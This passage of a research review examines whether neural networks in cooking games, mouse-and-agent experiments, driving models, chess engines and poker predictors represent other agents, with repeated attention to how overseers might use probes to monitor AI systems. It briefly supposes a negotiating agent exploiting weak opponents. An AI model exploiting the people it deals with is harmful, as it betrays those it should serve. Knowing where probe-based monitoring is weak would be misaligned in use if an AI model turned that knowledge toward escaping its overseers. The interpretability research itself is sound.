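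The hidden states also changed. In a two-dimensional projection, their averages after the switch lay close to those from episodes in which the agent had worked with the second kind of partner throughout. So the agent does not stick to its first impression. However, the projection is ambiguous in the same way as the probe, because the agent's orders changed along with its partner.

In the third experiment, the agent could not see its partner and received only its own position, its orientation and whatever it was holding. The partners only prepared ingredients, and some were far more erratic than others. Averaged over five kitchens, the recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

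The score of 1.08 is weak evidence about partner modelling, because an agent with neither sight nor memory would struggle to cook with anyone. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence, but the six test partners acted at random 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100% of the time, so the agent only had to distinguish good partners from hopeless ones. A rule such as "if there is no soup when I reach the pot, fetch the ingredients myself" might be enough. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe these agents as having internal models of their partners, which is a stronger claim than the soup counts support.

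The blind agents clarify the role of influence in the first experiment. They had no subtasks to assign, but they could still benefit from knowing how competent a partner was, because they could do more of the work themselves. The important factor is probably having a worthwhile response to the partner, whether or not it changes what the partner does.

### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

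In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, did alter the activity of interacting agents. They first recorded from pairs of mice simultaneously, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour. The recordings covered 9,006 glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite other neurons, in 13 pairs, and 3,331 GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit them, in 14 pairs.

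Their method looks for patterns of activity that rise and fall together in two brains. From the recordings they compute a matrix C, which holds the covariance of every neuron in one brain with every neuron in the other, and factor it as

C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

The first columns of W_X and W_Y give the weighted sums of neurons, one in each brain, that covary most strongly, and later columns give further pairs in decreasing order. The numbers on the diagonal of Δ measure the strength of each pair. The team counted a pair as shared only if it was stronger than those they found after shifting one recording in time. About 30% of the variance in the GABAergic neurons was shared, compared with about 5% in the glutamatergic ones. When a solid divider separated the mice, no significant shared pairs remained.

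The same analysis works on artificial networks. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents on a ten-by-ten grid, rewarding an explorer for visiting new squares and a chaser for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own 256-unit recurrent network and could see its opponent within a seven-by-seven window. Classifiers trained on an agent's network activity could detect collisions and whether the opponent was approaching or escaping. The classifiers failed on agents trained without a reward for collisions, which was to be expected because those agents had no information about the other agent's location.

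A more informative control let the agents without social rewards see each other. They still had almost no shared dimensions, so seeing another agent was not enough to produce them. The chaser's network represented its opponent's behaviour more strongly than the explorer's did, and chasers with stronger representations collided with their opponents more often.

The intervention removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity h just before the network chose an action. If the columns of P are those ten directions, the edited activity is

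h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random variance had no significant effect. The team did not attempt this in mice, where removing such specific patterns is technically difficult.

This shows that the chaser needs the shared dimensions to chase, but those dimensions contain information about both agents. In the mice, too, they reflected both an animal's own behaviour and its partner's. Removing them may therefore have erased the chaser's plan for pursuit along with anything it represented about the explorer. The random control does not rule this out, because the researchers derived it from time-scrambled activity, which would not isolate the chaser's plan. A stricter control would remove directions that encode only the chaser's own movements.

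A follow-up from the same laboratory separates these possibilities better. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents on opposite sides of a barrier. At first, each agent earned reward independently by visiting a target square and then a "water" square. In the second phase, they earned it only if both visited their target squares within two time steps of each other. Each agent's input included its partner's position in both phases, but hiding it hurt performance only in the second. Partner information also accounted for more of the network's activity after cooperative training, even after the researchers discounted what it shared with information about the agent itself. However, the agents had also trained for longer by then, which could explain some of the increase.

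Jiang and colleagues then identified "hold" units, which are most active when the agent is near its target and its partner is far away, and "proceed" units, which are most active when both are close. Removing the proceed units cut the number of visits by 73%. Removing the hold units barely changed the number of visits but led to more failed attempts, in which the partner did not follow in time. Removing random units had little effect, even when they accounted for as much variance. An agent that can no longer take its partner's absence into account would be expected to act too early, so this result is better evidence that the agent uses the information in these units than the chaser's general decline was for the chaser. However, the hold units track the partner's current position, which the agent can see, rather than where the partner intends to go.

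### Where such representations should form

Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that when they made the modelling agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the cooking alone. Their results and those from Los Angeles suggest a prediction for monitoring: a network trained by reward should represent a trait of another agent when different values of that trait call for different actions that the network can take.

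An overseer could use this to decide what to probe for. If a company trains a purchasing agent to haggle with many sellers and set its own offers, and some sellers give in more easily than others, the agent's network is likely to come to represent how easily each seller gives in. An agent that only places orders at listed prices is much less likely to do so. If the company later trains that second agent to negotiate, an earlier probe that found nothing is no longer good evidence that the agent lacks this representation.

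An agent can represent its partner's abilities even when it has little incentive to, since even the non-influential cook's memory contained some information about its partner's speed. Finding such a representation doesn't show how the agent will use it. A cook that has registered its partner's slowness can spare it the work it does badly, while a negotiator could use similar information to exploit a weak opponent. Shared activity between two networks isn't a sign of collusion, since it also occurred between the chaser and the explorer, which were opponents, and Zhang and colleagues found more of it in more aggressive pairs of mice.

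The prediction also applies only to networks trained by reward. Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer to predict two interacting automata. It had no actions to choose, yet a linear probe recovered its beliefs about each automaton with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The beliefs about the two automata occupied separate parts of the network's activity. Representing another agent helps such a network whenever it improves a prediction. Language models are first trained to predict text, much of it written by and about people with beliefs and plans, so they may represent other agents even when they would gain nothing by acting on that information.

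## Driving models and the movements of surrounding vehicles

Whether a car should brake can depend entirely on whether the car in the next lane is about to pull in. If networks learn to represent other agents when those agents affect what they should do, driving seems well suited to producing such representations. But in most recorded traffic a car can carry on as it is, so a network trained on recordings may perform well enough using only its own speed and the shape of the road.

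### High scores without watching the traffic

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of the data in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, is driving straight ahead. They trained a small network on only the car's own speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. The positions it planned for the next three seconds were on average 0.35 m from where the human driver went, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a full planner with cameras. When they fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse. It relied on the car's speed instead. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that zeroing VAD's speed input raises its error by more than 800%.

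NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, filters out the most trivial scenes, yet a planner can do well on it without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's view of the current scene with information stored from earlier drives past the same spot, which shows the road but not the cars now on it. The modified planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original, which used cameras. It did well partly because it drove cautiously and because its own speed and acceleration often showed that the car was already braking. Its score dropped much more on Bench2Drive, which has more demanding scenarios and lets the planner's actions affect what happens next.

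These results show that a planner can pass the tests without reacting to traffic, but not that a planner with working cameras ignores it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They erased a pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the plans that six released planners made with and without the pedestrian in view. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. Seeing the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). The recording car was standing still in many of these scenes, so the team gave the planners a false speed of 4 or 8 m/s to create conflicts, which may have confused some planners. At the recorded speeds alone, the planners avoided the pedestrian in one case out of 53.

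Forecasting models predict where vehicles and people will go but don't drive. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) measured how much each input contributed to the accuracy of several such models. On three standard datasets, including nuScenes, only the past movement of the vehicle or person being predicted mattered. On sports data, where players constantly react to each other, the models also used the other players' movements. The models could evidently learn about interactions, but the standard datasets did little to encourage it.

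Later forecasters do respond to other road users, though often to irrelevant ones. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had people mark every road user that influenced the recording car in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people labelled each scene and one vote was enough, but on average only 13% of the road users present qualified. Deleting all the others should leave a good forecast unchanged. For a model called MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but this hides large changes in both directions. The team therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene:

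(1/n) Σᵢ |error after deletionᵢ − error before deletionᵢ|

Deleting irrelevant vehicles changed the forecast error by an average of 0.141 m in one model, or 37.5% of the original error, and by at least 25% in every model tested. Most scenes barely changed, but a few changed by more than a metre. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that one reason is that the models use irrelevant vehicles to work out where the road is. When they deleted relevant road users, MultiPath++'s forecast improved in 42.7% of cases.

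Which neighbours help a forecast also depends on the training run. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a forecaster called QEANet and measured whether each neighbour improved or worsened each copy's forecasts. Repeated runs of one copy gave consistent results, but results from different copies agreed only about as often as expected by chance. Removing all the neighbours raised QEANet's average error on nuScenes only from 1.053 to 1.116. On the Waymo data, it raised the error of another forecaster, MTR, from 0.700 to 0.893, so the neighbours clearly helped there. An overseer should therefore not assume that a probe result from one training run will hold for a retrained copy.

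### Other cars on an eight-by-eight grid

All these experiments changed a model's inputs and looked at its outputs. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead looked for information about other cars in the activations of three models. An imitation model learned to copy human drivers' actions from up to 80,000 Waymo scenes, and a reinforcement model learned by trial and error in a simulator, using up to 10,000 scenes. The third model, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

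The team divided the area around the modelling agent's car into an 8 × 8 grid, with each cell 12.5 m wide. One set of probes predicted which cell another car would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later, and a separate set predicted the modelling agent's own future cell. The table shows how much higher the macro F1 was for probes on the activations than for the input baseline.

| Training scenes | Imitation: other car, 1 s | Imitation: other car, 4 s | Imitation: own car, 1 s | Reinforcement: other car, 1 s | Reinforcement: other car, 4 s | Reinforcement: own car, 1 s |
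|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.162 | 0.056 | −0.008 | 0.289 |
| 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.170 | – | – | – |

Other cars' future positions were easier to read from the imitation model's activations than from its input, and the gain grew until about 10,000 scenes. But the absolute scores were poor, with macro F1 below 0.10 for other cars and above 0.50 for the model's own car. Part of that difference comes from the labels. A car's own position one second ahead falls into one of a few cells near the middle of the grid, whereas other cars can be anywhere, and macro F1 gives rarely occupied cells the same weight as frequently occupied ones.

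The reinforcement model's result is more surprising, because it became a better driver while its activations came to hold less information that a linear probe could read about where other cars would be. Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, the share of runs in which it reached its goal rose from 87.5% to 98.9%, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. Over the same range, the gain for other cars shrank, and at four seconds it vanished. Jeon and colleagues think the model increasingly favoured its own plan and the near future.

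In the imitation model, other cars' positions were easier to read from an early layer than from a late one. With enough training data, the future position of the model's own car, one second later, was easier to read from the late layer. In the landmark agents that Matiisen and colleagues studied, information about partners also became harder to read closer to the output. An overseer who wants to know what a network represents about others should therefore probe early layers too.

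It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from what the models learned. Jeon and colleagues don't report probing an untrained network. They also trained the probes longer and on more examples when the driving model had seen more scenes, so a change down a column may partly reflect a better-trained probe.

The team also checked whether the probes did better on the cars that mattered. With more training data, the probes' advantage over the input baseline became larger for cars that would be close to the modelling agent one second later. Among nearby cars, however, the advantage was no greater for those approaching than for those moving away, so the models had learned to give less weight to distant cars but not to single out the cars most likely to hit them.

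### Empty roads and collisions

Jeon and colleagues removed random shares of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When they removed all of them, the model's car went off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though it had no other vehicles to avoid. The drop in performance was smaller for models trained on more data.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. Roelofs and colleagues similarly suspect that models use other vehicles to find the road. But the Waymo scenes almost always contain several vehicles, so the models could fail on an empty road just because it is unfamiliar, even if they don't rely on other vehicles. Replacing the other cars with harmless ones far from the planned route would help to separate these explanations.

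The most important result for safety concerns collisions. For each cell of the grid, the team compared the probability that the probe assigned to it shortly before a collision, w, with the average over whole episodes, a:

(w − a) / a

If the model predicted a collision, this value should rise near its own car several seconds before impact. In the imitation model, the signal was weak and scattered at 40, 30 and 20 steps before impact. It concentrated near the car only in the last 10 steps (one second), when it is usually too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyse.

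This doesn't show that the models usually notice danger late, because the analysis included only episodes that ended in a collision. If a model recognised a dangerous car three seconds ahead and braked in time, the episode would not be in the sample. Finding out whether late recognition causes crashes would require comparing these episodes with near misses that began in the same way. The probes were also weak four seconds ahead for cars in general, so a faint signal that early is expected even for a car the model handles well.

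The finding still limits how useful such a probe could be to an overseer as an alarm, because in the cases where a warning was most needed, it would have come about a second before impact. The absence of a signal might be more useful. If a car is on a collision course and the probe finds no trace of it in the model's predictions, a separate safety system could brake. That would require a more reliable probe than one with a macro F1 below 0.10.

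### Moving another car inside the network

To find out whether the models use these predictions, Jeon and colleagues adapted the intervention from the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues. In an early layer, each surrounding car has its own vector g of 128 activations. The team chose a cell for that car and added the probe's directions for it, averaged over the set S of time horizons:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₛ

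Here wₛ is the probe's direction for the chosen cell at horizon s, and α sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe decoded the modelling agent's own planned positions.

They did this in two situations. In the first, they changed a prediction in a way that should make the modelling agent respond, for example by placing another car on its planned path. In the second, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan improved.

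| Model | Plan adapted to an altered prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The decoded plan therefore changed in a little over 60% of cases for each model. Jeon and colleagues take this as evidence that predictions about other cars causally affect the model's own plan. They are probably right for at least some cases, but the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, where the edits changed the route the player took. Here, the measured change was in the output of a second probe, and nobody checked whether the car would have steered or braked differently. Calvin Cao found in the corridor task that an edit can shift a network's immediate outputs without changing the route an agent takes.

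The study also lacks the most useful control, a test with random directions of the same size. Its appendix gives a few examples in which the team moved another car to a randomly chosen cell. Sometimes the plan stayed the same, and in one case it turned into a zigzag, but the study doesn't report how often each happened. If random directions changed the driving plans as often as they redirected the Sokoban player, in about three cases out of ten, 36 out of 59 would still be well above that rate. Random directions might change the driving plans much more often, though, because moving a decoded position into another cell is easier than making a player finish a puzzle by a particular route.

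Some cases are more convincing than others because activations pass between cars inside the network. The direction for "this car will be in cell 12" could leak into the modelling agent's own vector and make the second probe output cell 12 for it too. Leakage can't explain why the plan moved out of the way when the team placed another car on the planned path, because it would have pulled the plan towards that car. The imitation model changed route successfully in 20 of 23 such cases. But when the team moved the car in front further ahead and the plan moved forward too, leakage would have produced the same result. The imitation model sped up in only 4 of 15 of these cases, compared with 11 of 16 for the reinforcement model and 13 of 18 for SMART, so the latter two look more flexible partly because of the more ambiguous test.

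### Steering a forecast

Edits have a clearer effect on networks that only forecast. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three forecasting transformers and classified the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in two datasets by direction, speed, acceleration and type of road user. Direction could be left, right, straight or stationary. Speed was low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h and high above that, with a separate class for reversing. They trained linear probes to read all four features from the activations.

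The speed probe was right 94.5% of the time on the Waymo data and 75.3% of the time on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, for a model that received equally long recordings. Low speeds make up 62% of the Waymo examples and 53% of those in Argoverse 2, so always guessing low speed would score that much. More importantly, the networks receive each road user's speed, acceleration and orientation as input, and the labels seem to describe this observed motion. The probes therefore show that the networks keep this information in a form that is easy to read out, but not that they infer anything about what a driver will do next.

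Taş and Wagner then built control vectors. For speed, they paired fast examples with slow ones, subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and took the main direction of these differences, v. While the network made a forecast, they added this direction to its activations:

h′ = h + τv

where τ sets the strength. The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ. With a version of the vector refined by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler components, a τ of −50 slowed the forecast by about 50%. The team also created a test in which every vehicle went on to travel at about half its real speed. Without retraining, the same edit cut the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17.

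This is good evidence that the network uses the direction, because the effect appears in its final output and is graded. The names of the vectors are less reliable. The speed vector is only 10.9 degrees from the vector leading from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" and 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector, so all three mostly mean "faster". An overseer who added the "vehicle" direction and saw the forecast change couldn't conclude that the network now represented the road user as a different type.

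In another example, Taş and Wagner added a strong "right" vector to the activations for a car that was turning left, and the model predicted that the car would stand still. They attribute this to the edit cancelling the left turn the network had observed, so that the car seemed not to have moved. If so, the vector altered the network's record of the car's past, and the network extrapolated from the altered record. A vector that represented where the driver wanted to go should have produced a right turn, or at least a left turn abandoned halfway.

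The design of RedMotion, one of the three networks, supports the same conclusion. Taş and Wagner probed and edited the part that processes only a road user's past motion, before the network combines it with the map and the other traffic. So that part can't yet contain a driver's response to a red light or a gap in the traffic.

### When a future position is an intention

A decoded future position is evidence of a driver's intention only if the driver could still have ended up somewhere else. Vehicles in the Waymo data travel at about 12 m/s on average, by Taş and Wagner's estimate. In one second, such a car covers 12 m, about the width of one cell in the grid used by Jeon and colleagues. If the driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s², the car covers 8 m, so it often ends up in the same cell. Over four seconds, the car travels 48 m if it keeps its speed, but stops after 9 m if the driver brakes that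 hard. The position label can therefore reflect a decision at four seconds, but at one second it mostly reflects the car's momentum.

The imitation model's gain over its input was largest at one second and fell to 0.016 at four seconds, when the fully trained reinforcement model had no gain. These two models, which drive, therefore show little evidence of representing other drivers' intentions. SMART is a better candidate because its gain held steady or rose slightly from one to four seconds, as one might expect of a network trained to predict everyone's path.

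Momentum is also a poor predictor for turning cars. When predicting one second ahead, with 80,000 training scenes, the imitation model's probes beat the input baseline by 11.5 percentage points of accuracy on cars going straight and by 8.3 points on turning cars. The 8.3-point gain is not negligible, but a car that will be turning in one second has often already begun to turn.

It is also unclear what the driving models receive as input. Jeon and colleagues list a "goal position" for each surrounding vehicle among the inputs. If that is accurate, the models don't have to infer where the other cars are heading, and a probe that found the destination would show only that the network had retained that input. But the entry may be a mistake, because the list includes no current position for those cars, and a model could hardly avoid them without one.

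Position labels also miss some intentions. A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic has a definite plan, but the car may not move for the next four seconds. A probe that correctly predicts "same cell" gives an overseer no information about the turn, and its score doesn't reflect whether the network has inferred the turn. A better test would match cars that have the same position and speed, some of which later turn while others go straight. If a probe could distinguish them before their paths diverge, and the input baseline could not, the network would have represented more than momentum.

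## Chess, poker and Capture the Flag players and their opponents

A network that anticipates a chess move has to work it out from the position, because chess pieces, unlike cars, have no momentum to extrapolate from. A strong player also has to anticipate the opponent's reply, so chess is a natural place to look for representations of another agent's plans.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The paper examines the network alone, with the search switched off. The network takes in a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives every legal move a probability. Each layer holds a vector of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares.

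The team used puzzles in which only one first move wins. In one example, the player (White) moves a knight to g6, the opponent's (Black's) only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and the player then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, assuming these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

### Patching one square at a time

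Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where the network stores information about later moves. The experimenter runs the network on two slightly different inputs, copies the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes a lot, that place held information that differed between the two inputs and affected the output.

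Here, the second input was the same puzzle with one small alteration, such as an extra pawn, which spoiled the winning move. The team chose alterations whose importance the smaller network hardly registered, so that patching would pick out whatever Leela computed beyond simple rules of thumb. They patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move, where p is the probability Leela gave it:

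log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the square of the first move also had large effects, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Patching shows where the network holds important information but not what the information is, so the team also trained a probe. It takes the vector h₁ at the square where the first move lands and compares it with the vector hᵧ at every candidate square y:

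P(third move lands on y) = softmax(hᵧᵀUᵀVh₁ + c)

U, V and c are learned. The probe found the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the team trained it on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe multiplies activations together, so it isn't linear, but the low score on the random copy shows that it could not have reached 92% by itself.

The network also uses this information. When the team cut a single link that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead to its own later move, but like the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, it concerns the agent's own plan rather than another agent's intentions.

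### The opponent's reply

The opponent's move was much harder to detect. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent moves to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there, so patching can't separate the two moves. In the other puzzles, the opponent moves to a different square, but that square did not stand out either.

Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but offer two guesses. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, which they selected so that even the smaller network could find it. Or the network may not need the reply to choose its first move, because a winning move looks no worse if the network overlooks the opponent's best defence.

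The test's design suggests another possibility. Patching can only reveal information that differs between the original and the altered position. The alterations barely affected the smaller network, which could find the opponent's reply. The best reply may therefore often have been the same in both positions, in which case patching its square would have replaced the information with identical information.

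A better test would use positions where a tempting first move fails only because of the opponent's reply. If the network represents that reply and uses it to choose a move, erasing the information should make the network play the tempting move.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves share a landing square. Leela's own fifth move affected its choice in most types of puzzle, and its seventh had a small effect. Cruz also looked at about 600 positions where Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

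Patching again found no significant direct role for the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, when they landed on squares that no other move used. But in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz's probes located both players' moves with high accuracy, generally doing best at layer 13. The network therefore contains information about the opponent's replies, although nobody has shown that the network uses it. The score for the second move is somewhat weaker evidence, because probes on an untrained network also did notably well on the first two moves.

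The fourth move, played by the opponent, was harder to decode than the fifth, played by Leela, even though the fifth is further ahead. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The selection of puzzles could also explain the difference. The player always has exactly one winning move, but Jenner and colleagues checked only at the second move that the opponent had an obvious reply. At the fourth, the opponent may have several moves that are about equally good, and a probe is scored as wrong if it predicts a different one from the puzzle's listed move.

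### Plans the network does not carry out

Even when the network's own plan can be decoded, the network may not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final layer produced a different one.

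Leela still looked ahead in these puzzles, which it failed to solve. Patching gave much the same pattern as before, and probes decoded the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But Leela's last layers favoured safer moves. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

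Some of that recovery may come from a general preference for attacking moves, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. In a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than restore solutions the network had already found.

If an intention is a plan an agent is committed to, a plan decoded from a middle layer is only a candidate for one. An overseer who treated every harmful plan found there as an intention would raise false alarms about plans the agent was about to drop. Similarly, an opponent's reply decoded from a middle layer may not be the one the network finally expects.

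### This opponent or any good opponent

The original Leela network takes in recent positions as well as the current one, but for these experiments Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position. Its input therefore contains nothing about who is playing. Its activations are the same whether a grandmaster or a beginner reached the position, so no probe could tell the two apart. Whatever the network encodes about the reply is a prediction of what a good player would do, rather than a model of a particular opponent.

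Learning more than that would not have helped the network in training, because its training games came from earlier versions of Leela playing against themselves. The opponent was always strong and played much as the network did, unlike the varied partners in Overcooked.

The difference between an opponent's best reply and the reply a player expects matters a great deal when the opponent is likely to make a mistake, but hardly at all when there is only one sensible reply, because most competent players will find it. Someone who sets a trap that most beginners would fall into but a strong player would avoid is relying on a belief about this particular opponent. An overseer watching for exploitation would need to find that belief, and a probe for the best reply would miss it.

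An experimenter can test whether a network models a particular player only if the network receives evidence about that player, such as their earlier moves or rating.

### Estimating how strong a player is

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The text did not include the players' ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model that can estimate a player's strength from the earlier moves should predict the later ones better.

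Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict the rating of the player with the white pieces, using activations from turns 25 to 35. Its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The margin is modest because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a probe that always predicts a rating in the middle of that range is rarely far off.

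Karvonen therefore gave the probe an easier task, deciding whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on an untrained copy. The trained model clearly contains information about skill that the untrained copy does not make available. But the test left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, so it doesn't show that the model can tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

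To see whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This difference, called a "skill vector", can be added to the activations or subtracted from them. The table shows how often the 16-layer model then beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at its weakest setting over 5,000 games.

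| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence on its own because a general disturbance to the model could also cause it, although the model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. A general disturbance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model seems to have taken the random opening moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves, even though it could predict better ones. A skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. A vector taken from the probe raised the win rate almost as much, to 42.2%, so the direction the probe reads also affects the model's moves.

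It is less clear whose skill the vector represents. The model is trained to predict both players' moves, so it has no side of its own. Chess sites usually pair people of similar strength, so a probe trained on White's rating could be reading the overall level of play. Karvonen's intervention doesn't settle this, because it applied the vector at every character, including those in the opponent's moves. Games between a strong player and a weak one would show whether the model keeps a separate estimate for each player.

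### Predicting a mistake without making it

A model that predicts a player's blunder may itself have all the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined this in Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves. Its inputs are a position and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The experimenters could therefore change the ratings while keeping the position and the network's weights the same.

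The researchers selected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts that players at the lowest rating will make a serious mistake and players at higher ratings will find the best move. They also defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight attacks two higher-value pieces at once. For each concept, they trained linear probes on equal numbers of positions with and without it.

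The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating. It should have been lower at low ratings if the network imitated weak players by failing to register threats. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 rating categories was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest.

The network's design accounts for some of this stability. Maia-2 first processes the board without the players' ratings. The ratings enter only in two later blocks, where they change how the network combines the board's features. By then, the network may already contain much of the information about threats. All the labels depend only on the current position, so the study doesn't show whether the network still represents longer plans when it imitates a beginner.

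Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the information at low ratings was good enough to support better moves. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only its output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, to give the best move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because the team chose positions in which the network predicts a mistake at the lowest rating. The 82.8% is more informative, since an output layer can only reweight what the activations already contain. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating did nearly as well, at 80.0%.

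The retrained layers had learned to act on one kind of threat that the network had already registered. They had not become better at chess in general, and they mostly did worse than the original layers on positions involving other concepts.

Maia-2's prediction of another player's move can therefore differ sharply from what its activations contain. This matters when probing a model for its beliefs about others. Suppose a probe finds that a sales agent's network represents a costly clause in a contract. This shows that the agent has the information, but not whether it expects the customer to notice the clause. To learn that, an overseer would need a second probe, trained on cases where the clause is the same and only the customer's awareness differs.

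The study can't show how Maia-2 represents an opponent, because the team always gave both players the same rating. An experimenter could instead vary the opponent's rating while keeping the rating of the player whose turn it is fixed. If the network has learned, for instance, that people take more risks against weaker opponents, its predictions should change.

### Beliefs about hidden cards

Chess players can see the whole board. In poker, each player's cards are hidden from the others, so anyone who wants to predict a bet has to consider which cards might lie behind it. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, put this argument in terms of a language model that predicts the next item in a record of a poker game. If z stands for the hidden facts, including the other players' cards, then

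P(next item | history) = Σ P(next item | z, history) × P(z | history)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The last term is a belief, the probability of each set of hidden cards given everything seen so far.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% with a weak one. The chance of a raise is 50%. If the opponent raises, the probability of a strong hand goes up to 80%. If the same habits apply to the next bet, the chance of another raise is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A model that ignored what the first raise implied about the cards would still predict 50%.

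An ideal predictor must therefore carry some information about the hidden cards. It doesn't need a full belief about them, because it can ignore differences between hands that would lead to the same play. A real network may fall short of this ideal by learning simpler rules, such as "players who have raised tend to raise again". A probe can test whether the network has formed a belief about the cards.

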